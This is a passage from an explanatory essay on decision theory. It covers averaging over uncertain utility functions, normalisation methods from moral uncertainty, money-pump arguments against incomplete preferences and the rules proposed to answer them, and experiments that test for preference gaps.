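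Boutilier looked for conditions under which the method makes sense. As Houlding explains it, the central condition is that all the candidate utility functions have the same best and worst outcomes and give them the same utilities. Suppose a friend is booking a holiday for the traveller. He knows that she likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and he thinks Bangkok is equally likely to be worth 0.6 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 for Amsterdam to 1 for Cardiff. If it is worth 0.6, Bangkok is exactly as good as a 60 per cent chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise. If it is worth 0.9, the chance is 90 per cent. He can therefore treat Bangkok as a 75 per cent chance of Cardiff. The average has a clear meaning because every utility in his calculation stands for a chance of the same prize.

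This condition fails for the two dishes, since the best dish under one candidate is the worst under the other. He could add a dinner she would certainly love and one she would certainly hate, and measure lamb and trout against those. But he would still have to assume that the difference between those two dinners matters equally to her under both candidates.

Houlding suggests ranking combinations of an outcome and a taste. For example, the fruit buyer would compare eating a banana as someone who loves bananas with eating an apple as someone who finds bananas disgusting. She then places every combination on a scale between the best and the worst, just as the traveller placed Bangkok between Amsterdam and Cardiff. Houlding admits that this is hard, because nobody can choose her own tastes, so she could never face these choices. The method also requires complete preferences over far more options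 than the ordinary theory does.

### Scales from the study of moral uncertainty

Philosophers have examined this problem most closely for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. Suppose a policy would halve average wellbeing but quadruple the population. The policy is wrong under average utilitarianism but required under total utilitarianism, because total wellbeing doubles. Someone unsure between the two theories might want to choose the option with the highest expected moral value, but neither theory includes a rate for converting its units into the other's.

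One group of proposals makes some statistic of the value functions equal across theories. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, compare several of these. Their methods apply equally well to a menu of ten dishes, five of them meat. On the first candidate, which still has a probability of 0.6, the wife likes all five meat dishes, including the lamb, and gives each a utility of 1 and everything else 0. On the second she likes only the trout, which has a utility of 1. The scores come out as follows:

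| Scale | What it makes equal | Lamb | Trout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Best minus worst | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Max–mean | Best minus average | 1.20 | 0.44 |
| Mean–min | Average minus worst | 1.20 | 4.00 |
| Variance | Spread around the average | 1.20 | 1.33 |

For the variance scale, he divides each function by its standard deviation, which is 0.5 for the first candidate and 0.3 for the second. The second function is nearly flat apart from the trout, so dividing by its smaller standard deviation stretches it more. Two of the scales favour the lamb and two favour the trout.

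Ted Lockhart proposed the range scale for moral theories. Amartya Sen, writing about comparisons between people, gave mean–min as an example of an alternative that seems no less fair, and Andrew Sepielli did the same with max–mean for theories. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively favour the variance scale. They want each theory to have an "equal say", and they give two ways of making that idea precise. The variance scale follows from reasonable assumptions under both, while each of its rivals does so under at most one.

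Equal say makes sense for people who share a decision, and perhaps for moral theories, but it is harder to see why it should apply to guesses about one person's taste in food. Suppose the wife slightly prefers lamb if one candidate is right, and detests it if the other is. All four scales stretch the slight preference until it counts as much as the strong one. But the candidates have no claim to fair treatment, and the husband wants to avoid spoiling his wife's evening.

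The result can also depend on dishes that he would never order. If the restaurant offers only two of the meat dishes, the trout and a pasta, the second candidate's standard deviation rises to 0.43 and the first candidate's stays at 0.5. The variance scale then puts lamb ahead by 1.20 to 0.92. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post about related work with the same three philosophers, notes that every normalisation that respects unanimous preferences depends on irrelevant alternatives, unless it lets a single function decide everything. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend setting the scale once, over all the menus that the agent might face, weighted by how likely they are. Tonight's menu then can't change the exchange rate, but the husband needs probabilities for menus as well as for tastes.

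A shared reference, such as money, is more promising for him. Suppose that on the first candidate his wife would pay £20 to have lamb instead of trout, and on the second £40 to have trout instead of lamb. If a pound is worth the same to her either way, lamb scores 0.6 × 20 = 12 and trout scores 0.4 × 40 = 16. Unlike the statistical scales, this scale reflects how much she cares about the dishes compared with other things.

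But changing the reference can change the answer. Suppose she would pay £5 for dessert under the first candidate and £10 under the second. The dish she prefers is then worth 4 desserts under either candidate, and lamb wins by 2.4 to 1.6. Under the second candidate, she must care either less about money or more about dessert, and the husband has to decide which. If his candidates really differ only in how she feels about lamb and trout, both references will give the same exchange rate. Rival moral theories often differ about nearly everything, so a shared reference is harder to find.

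### Doing without a scale

The simplest way to avoid exchange rates is to follow the most probable candidate. The corresponding view about morality is disparagingly called "My Favourite Theory". Gustafsson (2022) argues against this view in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, having earlier defended it with Olle Torpman.

His main example can be adapted to the restaurant. The husband initially thinks the two candidates equally likely, but a friend is about to give him a hint that will raise the probability of one of them to 0.6. He will then choose between a risky dish, worth 5 on the candidate the hint supports and 1 on the other, and a safe dish, worth 4 on both. If he follows the more probable candidate, he will order the risky dish whatever the hint is. If the first candidate is true, the hint will support it with probability 0.6, so this plan is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4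 on that candidate. By symmetry, it is also worth 3.4 on the second. Always ordering the safe dish is worth 4 on either, so his plan is worse on every candidate, and showing this doesn't require comparing the candidates' scales.

Gustafsson extends the objection to variance normalisation and to other methods that avoid genuine comparisons between theories. A husband who rescaled both functions to fit each new pair of dishes would make the same mistake, since the functions would then count equally each time. He would avoid it by settling on one exchange rate at the start and keeping to it, because at any fixed rate a plan that is worse on both functions also has a lower average.

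The most cautious approach is to rank one option above another only when all the candidates agree, as the unanimity rule does with admissible functions. This requires neither probabilities nor a common scale, and the resulting ranking is transitive because each candidate's ranking is. But it leaves the husband without a ranking of the lamb and the trout. Unlike an agent with a gap in its preferences, he could get one by learning more.

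Minimising maximum regret (*minimax regret*), as the investor could do with her stocks, usually does give an answer. The husband finds each dish's largest shortfall across the candidates, rather than across economic scenarios, and picks the dish whose largest shortfall is smallest. Suppose the menu also has a risotto worth 0.7 on both candidates. With the original numbers, lamb and trout could each fall short by 1, but the risotto by only 0.3, so he orders the risotto.

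This rule needs no probabilities. It improves on maximising the lowest score because moving a function's zero point doesn't affect it, since a shortfall is a difference between two utilities. But the rule still needs the functions to share a common unit. If the risotto sells out, lamb and trout tie. If we then double the second function, lamb could fall short by 2 and trout by only 1, so he must order trout.

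### Preparing for the worst utility function

An adviser often has no list of candidate utility functions but knows some facts about the client's tastes, and wants a choice that is acceptable for every function that fits those facts. The adviser may know, for instance, that the client is averse to risk and prefers particular lotteries to others. In *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*, Armbruster and Delage turn the search for the best option into optimisation problems that a computer can solve, for several different aims.

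Two of those aims are to maximise the lowest possible expected utility and to maximise the lowest possible *certainty equivalent*. The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the sure sum that the client finds exactly as good as the lottery. The two aims can lead to opposite advice. Suppose a risk-averse client finds an even chance of £100 or nothing at least as good as a sure £30. The adviser sets the utility of nothing at 0 and the utility of £100 at 1, and has to choose between that lottery and a sure £40.

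- *Lowest expected utility.* The lottery is worth 0.5 on every function. A sure £40 could be worth as little as 0.4, if the client is almost neutral about risk. The adviser picks the lottery.
- *Lowest certainty equivalent.* The lottery could be worth as little as £30 to her, if she is as averse to risk as her answer allows. A sure £40 is always worth £40. The adviser picks the £40.

Using expected utility here requires fixing both ends of the scale, which treats the difference between nothing and £100 as equally important on every utility function. Certainty equivalents are in pounds, so rescaling a utility function doesn't affect them, but an adviser who uses them still has to accept the pound as the common measure of how badly the advice might turn out. A third approach avoids worst-case scores. The adviser can choose by any criterion, such as the highest average return, among the investments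 that the client would find at least as good as a given benchmark on every function that fits the facts.

### Going by the more probable preference

A rule that uses probabilities but no scale is to prefer x to y whenever the person one is choosing for is more likely to prefer x to y than the reverse. For two dishes, this tells the husband to order lamb at 0.6 against 0.4, and doubling a function makes no difference. With three dishes it can run in a circle. Suppose he thinks these three orders are equally likely:

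| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order | x | y | z |
| Second order | y | z | x |
| Third order | z | x | y |

She prefers x to y on the first and third orders, y to z on the first and second, and z to x on the second and third. Each of these preferences has a probability of two thirds, so he would rank x above y, y above z, and z above x. Every order his wife might have is complete and transitive, so the cycle comes entirely from his rule.

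Requiring a higher probability still allows cycles on longer menus. With ten dishes and ten equally likely orders, each made by moving the top dish of the previous order to the bottom, each dish in the first order is preferred to the next with a probability of 90 per cent, and the last is preferred to the first with the same probability. Only requiring certainty rules out such cycles for menus of every size. If the husband requires all three orders in the table to agree, he ranks no dish above another, so there is no cycle.

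Statistical scales produce the same cycle if he refits them to each pair of dishes. With only two options, equalising the range or the variance makes the options differ by the same amount under every candidate, so he chooses the dish he more probably prefers. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every method of this kind generates cycles when it sets the scale separately for each decision, which is one reason they set it only once. Expected expected utility with a fixed scale cannot produce a cycle, because every dish has a single score.

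### What a question is worth

If the husband could reach his wife, he could ask which dish she prefers. On the original scale, ordering without asking gives him an expected score of 0.6. If he asks and she answers truthfully, he will order the dish she prefers and score 1. Asking is therefore worth 0.4, the probability that he would otherwise have ordered the wrong dish. Keeping the order open until she arrives is worth the same amount, which is also the difference in value between Kreps's full menu and the lamb-only one.

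The value of a question is the expected score of the best option once the answer is known, averaged over the possible answers, minus the expected score of the best option now. If asking is free and the husband updates his probabilities correctly, this is never negative, because he could always ignore the answer. Suppose he asks a friend instead of her, and the friend names the right dish 80 per cent of the time. Following the friend's advice gives an expected score of 0.8, so the question is worth 0.2. Asking a friend who is right only 60 per cent of the time is worth zero, because the husband does equally well by ordering lamb whatever the friend says.

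The value of asking also depends on the scale. If the second function is doubled, then without asking he would order trout and expect to score 0.8. With her answer he would expect 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4, so asking is worth 0.6. If scores are instead measured by what she would pay for the dish she prefers, her answer raises the expected score from £16 to £28, so he should ask if the trouble of reaching her costs less than £12.

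Minimax regret gives a different account of the value of asking. If only lamb and trout are available, her answer cuts the largest possible shortfall from 1 to 0, even if he is already 99 per cent sure that she wants lamb. Averaging would put the value of asking in that case at 0.01. Someone who uses minimax regret to avoid relying on rough probabilities may therefore end up asking about things he practically knows.

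A series of questions can also stop early. Houlding describes a method by Chajewska and colleagues that starts with a probability distribution over utility functions and chooses questions one at a time until one decision stands out as best. The husband doesn't need to learn how much his wife likes each of the ten dishes if she first answers that she had fish for lunch and couldn't face it again.

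## Whether an agent with gaps can avoid losing by its own lights

Unlike the husband, a person with a gap in her own preferences can't settle her choice by asking someone. The choice stays open each time she faces it, so she may decide one way today and the other way tomorrow. Critics argue that this freedom can lead her to lose something she wants.

Suppose a woman has no preference between a skiing holiday and a beach holiday, and an extra $20 wouldn't change that. She has a skiing voucher and $20. A trader offers her a beach voucher for both, and she accepts. He then offers her a skiing voucher for the beach voucher, and she accepts that too. Neither trade went against her preferences, but she now has the skiing voucher she started with, but not the $20. If A is the skiing voucher alone, A+ the skiing voucher with the $20, and B the beach voucher, she has gone from A+ to B to A.

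### What the money pump assumes

An indifferent person would have refused the first trade, because she would prefer A+ to B. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, builds his case against gaps on this difference. He notes that relabelling all of an expected-utility maximiser's indifferences as gaps would make her no easier to exploit. A person with gaps can be exploited because her gaps persist when an option is made slightly worse. Gustafsson treats this persistence as part of what he means by a gap. He adds the substantive assumption that if a gap persists under a small worsening of one option, it also persists under some small worsening of the other.

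The argument shares several assumptions with the pump against cycles:

- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
- If some possible situation would force a person with certain preferences to be irrational, those preferences are themselves irrational, however unlikely the situation is.
- What a person may choose at any point depends only on what she can still reach from there, and not on what she has already turned down. Gustafsson calls this *Decision-Tree Separability*.

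A money pump forces an agent with cyclic preferences into a loss because she prefers each trade she makes. The woman with the vouchers could have kept A+ or, later, kept B. Her preferences allow the loss but don't force it, and the second assumption applies only to preferences that force an agent into irrationality.

The pump against gaps therefore needs the further premise that if a person may make each of the choices in a plan, she may follow the whole plan. Each trade was permissible, so by this premise making both was permissible. But making both amounts to paying $20 for a voucher she already had, which the first assumption forbids. Gustafsson concludes that rational preferences have no gaps. A defender of gaps can reply that the two trades are acceptable separately but not together, or that the second trade is no longer acceptable after the first. Giving the second reply means rejecting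 Decision-Tree Separability.

### A loss that prospectism permits

Martin Peterson's *weak money pump* of 2015 applies the same two trades to prospectism, Hare's rule that an agent may choose an option if it is best on at least one completion of her preferences. She may trade A+ for B because some completions rank B above A+, and then trade B for A because others rank A above B. No single completion supports both trades, since it would have to rank A above A+, but prospectism lets her use a different completion for each. Peterson argues that we should reject any theory that permits a series of choices the agent knows in advance will lead to a sure loss.

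The agent would avoid the loss if she applied prospectism to whole plans. When she first meets the trader, she can end up with A+, B or A, and A is not best on any completion. But she needs a reason to keep to the plan once she holds B, because applying prospectism afresh at that point would again let her take A.

Kim Kaivanto's *Ensemble prospectism* (2017) answers Peterson by changing the rule. The agent consults the whole set of completions instead of relying on any one of them, and Kaivanto shows that the resulting rule is immune to the weak money pump. A simple count, which is not his own formula, suggests why this can help. Leaving out ties, there are three completions:

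| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First completion | A+ | A | B |
| Second completion | A+ | B | A |
| Third completion | B | A+ | A |

A+ is above B on two of the three completions, and B is above A on two of the three. An agent who followed the majority of completions would therefore refuse both trades. But counting completions ranks options that her preferences leave unranked, and the ranking depends on what else is on the list. B beats A here only because the list includes an improved version of A. If we add an improved version of B, there are six completions, and A is above B on half of them.

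### Remembering what one has turned down

The simplest protection against the pump is Bewley's rule of inertia, under which the agent keeps what she has unless she prefers the alternative. She therefore never gives up A+ for B. If her preferences are transitive, she prefers what she gets in each trade to everything she held before, so the pump cannot work on her.

When the trades come in the opposite order, inertia can keep the agent from getting something she prefers. Suppose she holds A and can swap it for B, then swap B for A+, which she prefers to A. She doesn't prefer B to A, so inertia keeps her at A. Thinking ahead doesn't help, because she knows inertia would also stop her from swapping B for A+.

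Elliott Thornley, who proposes building AI systems with deliberate gaps in their preferences, suggests a less restrictive rule. Under his *Caprice Rule*, an agent who has turned down an option does not later choose anything if she prefers the option she turned down. The woman may swap A+ for B, but she may not then swap B for A, because she has already given up A+, which she prefers to A. The rule never requires her to act against a preference. She must keep B in this case, but she doesn't prefer A to B.

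By contrast, someone whose preferences run in a cycle may have to stick to a plan she would prefer to abandon. The woman with a gap in her preferences only has to choose between options those preferences permit, and she uses her history to choose between them.

Defenders of Decision-Tree Separability will still find the rule odd. Suppose another woman has the same preferences but was given the beach voucher as a present. Both women now hold B, and the trader offers them A. The rule lets the second woman accept but not the first, although both can now get the same things and refusing A won't bring the first woman's money back. A defender of the rule can answer that her refusal need not be justified by what she can still get, since her preferences gave her no reason to accept. The rule does require a memory, and a way to tell where one series of choices ends and the next begins. If she goes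 to the beach this year, it is not obvious that the $20 she gave up should limit her choice of holiday next year.

Stated this way, the Caprice Rule depends only on past choices, so it prevents losses but not missed gains. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, by Sami Petersen (not the Peterson of the weak money pump), proposes a rule that prevents both. It builds on Strong Maximality, a principle from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Under this principle, an agent eliminates every option to which she prefers another, and then every option she finds exactly as good as one she has eliminated. The second step matters only if her preferences are not transitive. Bradley proves that Strong Maximality always leaves at least one option if and only if no chain of weak preferences that includes a strict one leads back to its start.

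Petersen applies this test to plans. At each point, the agent finds which of the plans still available pass the test. If some of these also passed at the start, she drops the rest. In the trader's pump, the plans ending in A+ or B pass at the start, and the plan ending in A fails. Once she holds B, keeping it and swapping it for A both pass, but only keeping it passed at the start, so she keeps it. When the trades run from A through B to A+, keeping A fails at the start, so she swaps A for B. She may then keep B or swap it for A+.

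Petersen proves that this rule protects an agent from sure losses and from missing sure gains, on three accounts of how people plan. One kind of planner picks the best-looking plan at every step and assumes that she will follow it. A sophisticated planner predicts her later choices and works backward from them. A resolute planner settles on a plan at the beginning and keeps to it. The result also covers uncertain outcomes, though for the first kind of planner it requires that the probability of an event does not depend on what she plans to do afterwards. The sophisticated planner needs the history-sensitive part of the rule, because Strong Maximality alone does not guarantee that she avoids dominated results.

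These results answer the claim that anyone with gaps must be open to exploitation. They don't answer Gustafsson's charge of irrationality for someone who accepts Decision-Tree Separability, because he doesn't claim that people with gaps are likely to lose money. His argument requires only a possible situation in which they may lose it.

### Acting as if the gap were closed

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell raise a different objection. They argue that an agent who avoids every dominated plan will end up behaving as if she had complete preferences. They illustrate gaps with an agent who prefers pepperoni to mushroom on pizza but has no preference between anchovy and either of the others. Two people sharing a pizza can produce such preferences if each can veto any change. They swap toppings only if both prefer the new one, so the pair follows inertia.

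A coin toss shows what the vetoes can cost them. Suppose the pair is equally likely to start with a mushroom or an anchovy pizza. If they get mushroom, they can swap it for anchovy. If they get anchovy, they can swap it for pepperoni. They have four possible policies:

| Policy | Result if they start with mushroom | Result if they start with anchovy |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | Mushroom | Anchovy |
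| Make both swaps | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
| Swap mushroom only | Anchovy | Anchovy |
| Swap anchovy only | Mushroom | Pepperoni |

With vetoes, they refuse both swaps and have an even chance of mushroom or anchovy. If they agreed in advance to make both swaps, they would have an even chance of pepperoni or anchovy. The chance of anchovy is the same, and pepperoni replaces mushroom, so both people should welcome the agreement. If the two starting pizzas were not equally likely, they could keep the chance of anchovy fixed by making one of the swaps only some of the time.

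This choice has the same structure as Hare's coin toss, so someone who compares options state by state can deny that they lose anything by vetoing. But under Stochastic Dominance or the unanimity rule, an agent must not refuse both swaps. The same is true under Petersen's rule, because he represents preferences by a set of utility functions.

The other three policies remain open to them. Each is best on some admissible utility function, and each is also what a person with complete preferences might do. Making both swaps fits a ranking of pepperoni, then anchovy, then mushroom. Swapping only mushroom fits a ranking with anchovy at the top, and swapping only anchovy fits one with anchovy at the bottom. Refusing both swaps is the only policy that fits no complete ranking with pepperoni above mushroom, because it would put mushroom at least level with anchovy and anchovy at least level with pepperoni,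 and so mushroom at least level with pepperoni. Someone who saw only the pair's choices would therefore have no evidence of a gap in their preferences.

Petersen answers that a preference concerns what an agent may choose, not only what she does choose. Three policies are acceptable to the pair, but no single utility function makes all three best. The first and second tie only if pepperoni and anchovy are equally good, and the first and third only if anchovy and mushroom are, so a three-way tie would make pepperoni no better than mushroom. Someone who saw the pair swap mushroom for anchovy once and inferred a settled taste for anchovy could easily be wrong about their next order.

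Both sides are partly right. The pair still has a gap when choosing a policy, so avoiding dominated policies has not made their preferences complete. But they had to give up leaving things as they are, which had seemed the natural behaviour for someone with a gap. This matters a great deal to someone who wanted a gap so that an agent would not work to move from one option to the other, though it matters little to a person asking whether her preferences are rational.

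Petersen argues that when an agent knows what choices are coming, carrying out an acceptable plan never by itself shrinks her set of acceptable plans. His argument for this is conceptual, and he proves theorems only for agents who meet choices they hadn't considered. Suppose the woman thinks she is only choosing between A+ and B, and takes B. The trader then surprises her by offering A. She has to refuse the offer to avoid a loss, so she treats B as better than A although she has no preference between them. Petersen accepts that here her history has partly closed the gap.

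He then sets limits on how much freedom she can lose in cases without chance events. If the new choices bring no new outcomes, her options stay as open as they were. Suppose instead that they do bring new outcomes, and that all possible outcomes fall into classes, with two outcomes comparable if and only if they are in the same class. She then remains free to choose among the best members of the different classes. For example, if the only possible outcomes were three skiing holidays and three beach holidays, differing in price, she could always choose between the best skiing holiday and the best beach holiday.

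Most people's preferences don't divide this way. The traveller, for example, has no preference between Bangkok and a lottery whose chance of Cardiff is between 60 and 85 per cent. She can compare Bangkok with a 90 per cent chance of Cardiff, and a 90 per cent chance with a 70 per cent chance, but she can't compare Bangkok with the 70 per cent chance. Her outcomes therefore don't fall into separate classes, and the theorem doesn't apply to her.

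Her past choices can close most of the gap in her preferences. Suppose she holds a ticket to Bangkok and turns down an 80 per cent chance of Cardiff. Under the Caprice Rule she must now refuse a 70 per cent chance, which she could have accepted earlier. The range in which she is free to swap has shrunk from 60–85 per cent to 80–85 per cent. If she then declined 84 per cent, it would shrink to 84–85 per cent. She never has to act against a preference, but after enough offers someone could predict her choices well by treating Bangkok as worth about an 85 per cent chance of Cardiff.

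### Better for each person, with no better outcome

Remembering past choices is no help against an argument that involves only one choice. Tarsney and colleagues give such an argument, aimed at gaps in how good outcomes are. Suppose that neither an artist's life, a, nor a banker's life, b, is better for a person than the other, and that a slightly better-paid artist's life, a+, is better than a but still not better than b. Two people face one of these lotteries, both decided by the same fair coin:

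| | First lottery, heads | First lottery, tails | Second lottery, heads | Second lottery, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | a | b | a+ | b |
| Second person | b | a | a+ | b |

Each person has an even chance of a or b under the first lottery and an even chance of a+ or b under the second. The second lottery improves one of the lives each person might lead without changing its probability, so it looks better for both of them, and therefore better overall. Tarsney and colleagues call the principle behind this step *Personal Good*. It applies only when each person is equally likely to exist under both lotteries. One lottery is then better if it gives everyone at least as high a chance of a life at least as good as any given life, and gives someone a higher chance.

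The first lottery, however, always produces one artist and one banker, while the second produces either two well-paid artists or two bankers. If neither life is better, it is hard to see why two artists or two bankers would be better than one of each, and a small rise in pay should not change that. Then no outcome of the second lottery is better than any outcome of the first, so by Negative Dominance the second lottery is not better.

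Someone might object that two well-paid artists are better than one artist and one banker, because the artist gains and the other person is no worse off. Tarsney and colleagues reply that such reasoning leads to cycles. If we replace the two states in gambles W, X, Y and Z with two people, each result is better than the next for one person and worse for nobody, and the last compares with the first in the same way. People who value equality might also prefer two artists to a mixed pair. We can then improve a life in the first lottery instead of the second, so Personal Good favours the lottery with the less equal outcomes.

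The same conflict arises for many other supposed gaps. If b stands for never existing, the first lottery creates exactly one person and the second creates either two people or nobody. Some philosophers hold that adding a person whose life is only slightly good makes a population neither better nor worse. This view is attractive partly because it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion that a vast population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one of excellent lives, but it conflicts with the two principles in the same way. If we replace the two people with two groups, the view that no exact rate converts total welfare into equality also conflicts with them.

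### What a defender of gaps can give up

Tarsney and colleagues also consider how a defender of gaps might resist their argument. They grant that it seems backwards for a principle about lotteries to settle whether an artist's life is better than a banker's, since one would expect the value of lives to come first.

A defender could give up Personal Good. Some egalitarians reject it because they prefer a coin toss that gives both people the same result to one that gives each person slightly better chances but is certain to leave them unequal. One can also doubt that a lottery is good *for* anybody, since nobody benefits from how her life might have gone. But these reasons have nothing to do with gaps. A defender who relies on them has to say that a lottery can be unambiguously better for each person without being better overall, and find a reason for this that applies to the artist and the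 banker.

To motivate giving up Negative Dominance instead, Tarsney and colleagues sketch a view on which what matters is how things go for each person, and an outcome's overall value only summarises this. Comparing only overall values can therefore leave out something that matters. In the example, the second lottery is better for both of the only two people affected, even though neither of its possible outcomes is better overall.

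The defender can also keep the weaker principle that one lottery is better than another only if, on every completion of the ranking, *some* outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. The second lottery meets this condition, because two well-paid artists are better than one artist and one banker on any completion that ranks the artist's life at least as high as the banker's, and two bankers are better on any other. Tarsney and colleagues conjecture that this principle is consistent with Personal Good whenever the number of possible outcomes is finite. But without Negative Dominance, the defender has to give up the state-by-state case for turning down Hare's sweetened gamble.

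With infinitely many possible outcomes, Personal Good and Negative Dominance can conflict even if nothing has a gap. Tarsney and colleagues describe a lottery in which every good life is worth 1 and every bad life −1:

| State | Probability | Good lives | Bad lives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2/9 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | 4/27 | 3 | 4 | −1 |

The pattern continues without end. People have bad lives in the first state in which they exist and good lives in every later one, so anyone who exists has a two-thirds chance of a good life. In a second lottery, every good life becomes bad and every bad life becomes good. Each person's chance of a good life falls to one third, but total welfare is certain to be 1 instead of −1. Personal Good implies that the first lottery is better, although its outcome is certain to be worse by total welfare.

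At least one of the two principles is therefore not true in general, which weakens the argument against gaps. But the example also makes it harder to defend gaps by rejecting Negative Dominance and keeping Personal Good, because in this case Personal Good also conflicts with the much weaker principle that one lottery is better than another if every outcome of the first is better than every outcome of the second.

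## What experiments show about gaps and cycles

People's choices alone rarely show whether they have gaps or cycles, which is a separate question from whether gaps and cycles are rational. Suppose a woman must choose between a skiing voucher and a beach voucher, and takes the beach voucher. She may prefer the beach, be indifferent, have a gap, or have chosen by mistake. If she takes the skiing voucher when asked again, that shows only that she lacks a settled preference that she always acts on.

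### Telling a gap from indifference and noise

The small-improvement test can separate a gap from indifference, because an indifferent person will prefer whichever option gets a small bonus. Economists often run the test with a *price list*, where each row compares the same fixed option with an alternative slightly better than the one in the row before. If a person's preferences are transitive, she can be indifferent on at most one row, so having no preference on several rows suggests a gap.

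Another design lets people put off the choice. According to *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2015), Danan and Ziegelmeyer found in 2006 that people would postpone choosing between lotteries and sure sums until a later session, even at a small cost. An indifferent person has no reason to pay for a delay, but someone who expects to know her own tastes better by the later session does, as in Kreps's theory of menus. Postponement may therefore reveal an uncertain preference instead of a gap.

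Experimenters can also offer to toss a coin for a participant. She may welcome the offer because she can't rank the two options, because she is indifferent between them, or because she positively likes the mixture. Asking what she would pay for the toss helps identify the last case, because someone who likes the mixture should pay something for it.

Repeating a question shows how stable a person's answers are, but it can't by itself show whether someone who switches has a gap in her preferences, has changed her mind or wasn't paying attention.

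### Price lists with a random option

Cettolin and Riedl gave 55 people, mostly students at Maastricht University, a list of 21 choices between two urns of 100 red and black balls. Drawing a ball of their chosen colour would win them €15. One urn had an unknown mix of colours, which stayed the same throughout. The other had a known mix, which changed by five balls with each choice, from a certain win in the first to a certain loss in the last. For any choice, participants could instead tick a box to say they were indifferent, and a fair random device would then choose the urn.

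Someone who assigns a single probability to winning from the unknown urn should tick the box at most once. Cettolin and Riedl left out 20 people who had chosen a plainly worse option on the first or last row. Of the remaining 35, 48 per cent ticked the box at least twice, usually on consecutive rows. (Including everyone gave similar results.)

Carelessness does not seem to explain this. When Cettolin and Riedl replaced the unknown urn with a sure €7.50 for a new group, 90 per cent of the 40 people they analysed ticked the box at most once. For a third group, they raised the unknown urn's prize to €20. Someone who values money linearly and thinks her chance of winning from that urn is between 33 and 47 per cent should be undecided when the known urn's chance is between 35 and 45 per cent at the old prize, and between 45 and 60 per cent at the new one. The ticks did move towards higher chances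 for the known urn, as this predicts.

A taste for randomising could still explain the puzzling pattern. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019) reports a further experiment on people who showed it. About half of them behaved as if they had gaps, about a third as if they liked to randomise, and the rest in a way that fitted both. If about half of all participants show the pattern, then roughly a quarter of participants show clear evidence of a gap.

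Agranov and Ortoleva, in *Ranges of Randomization*, found far more randomising. They analysed the choices of 148 students at the University of California, Irvine, who could take either option for certain on each row or mix the two in steps of 10 per cent. About three quarters mixed over a range of rows in at least two of the three questions, and only 21 per cent never did. Choosing between a sure sum and an even chance of $20 or nothing, the students on average mixed for every sum from $5.30 to $11.90.

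A range this wide is hard to explain if people average over the utility functions they might have, as in expected expected utility. Averaging gives the lottery a single value in dollars, so someone who averages would have a reason to mix on at most one row. But the range fits other theories with complete preferences, in which someone can prefer a mixture of two options to either one. Agranov and Ortoleva also mention fear of regret, since leaving the decision to chance may make a bad result feel less like one's fault. They cite a questionnaire by Dwenger and colleagues in which only a few people gave such reasons, and most gave answers that suggested gaps in their preferences.

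The two experiments produced different results for choices between lotteries and sure sums. Only 10 per cent of Cettolin and Riedl's participants used the random option more than once in such choices, whereas most of Agranov and Ortoleva's used it over wide ranges. One difference is that Cettolin and Riedl's participants could have only an even chance of each option, and had to describe themselves as indifferent to get it. A person with a gap might reasonably avoid saying she is indifferent. Whatever the explanation, neither result is a good estimate of how many people have gaps.

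The way an experimenter asks can affect the preferences people express, even if everyone gives a definite answer. Cailloux and Destercke describe research by Tversky and colleagues in which people either chose between two options or adjusted one until it was as good as the other. The two methods should reveal the same preferences, but people gave more weight to the most prominent criterion when choosing than when adjusting. One explanation is that they had no clear preference before they were asked, and another is that they had a different complete preference under each method.

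### Ruling out a taste for mixing

Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, looked for choices that no plausible complete preferences could explain. In each of 12 rounds, 218 students at the University of Toronto saw two shapes and could win 30 Canadian dollars by betting on the larger one. They could bet on either shape or randomise between the two bets with any probability.

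Participants also compared each bet with lotteries that offered the same prize with a known probability. A participant could name either a single probability at which she would switch from the bet to the lottery or an interval of probabilities. If the lottery's probability fell inside her interval, a coin toss decided whether she got the bet or the lottery.

Suppose she gives the interval from 45 to 55 per cent for both bets. She then rejects a 54 per cent lottery and chooses a coin toss between that lottery and the left bet. The toss gives her a 77 per cent chance of winning if the left shape is larger and 27 per cent if the right one is. She also chooses the corresponding toss with the right bet, which reverses the two chances.

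If her preferences are complete, each choice shows that she finds the toss at least as good as the lottery. If they are also convex, she must find an even mixture of the two tosses at least as good as the lottery. But whichever shape is larger, that mixture gives her a 52 per cent chance of winning, which is worse than the lottery's 54 per cent. A person with a gap in her preferences avoids the contradiction, because she can choose a toss without finding it at least as good as the lottery.

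Participants randomised between the two bets in 63 per cent of the rounds. Halevy and colleagues could attribute 32 per cent of those rounds to indifference and another 38 per cent to complete, convex preferences. They interpret the remaining 30 per cent, which neither explained, as evidence of gaps. They regard this share as a lower bound, since someone with gaps may also make choices that fit complete preferences. Seventy-three per cent of participants had at least one round that was inconsistent with complete, convex preferences, but only 19 per cent had five or more.

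Two pairs of shapes show the difference between indifference and a gap well. One was a pair of squares and the other a pair of rectangles, and the areas in the two pairs were almost the same:

| | Squares | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate of correct bets | 58% | 55% |
| Named exactly 50 per cent for both bets | 50% | 18% |
| Gave an interval for at least one bet | 32% | 54% |
| Inconsistent with complete, convex preferences | 19% | 28% |

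The squares and the rectangles were about equally hard to compare correctly, but participants could compare the squares by the length of one side, while for the rectangles they had to weigh width against height. They were more often indifferent about the squares and more often undecided about the rectangles.

All participants presumably wanted the 30 dollars, so any gaps came from their beliefs about the shapes. Measuring the shapes could have resolved these gaps, unlike the graduate's gap between law and poetry.

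### Letting people say they do not know

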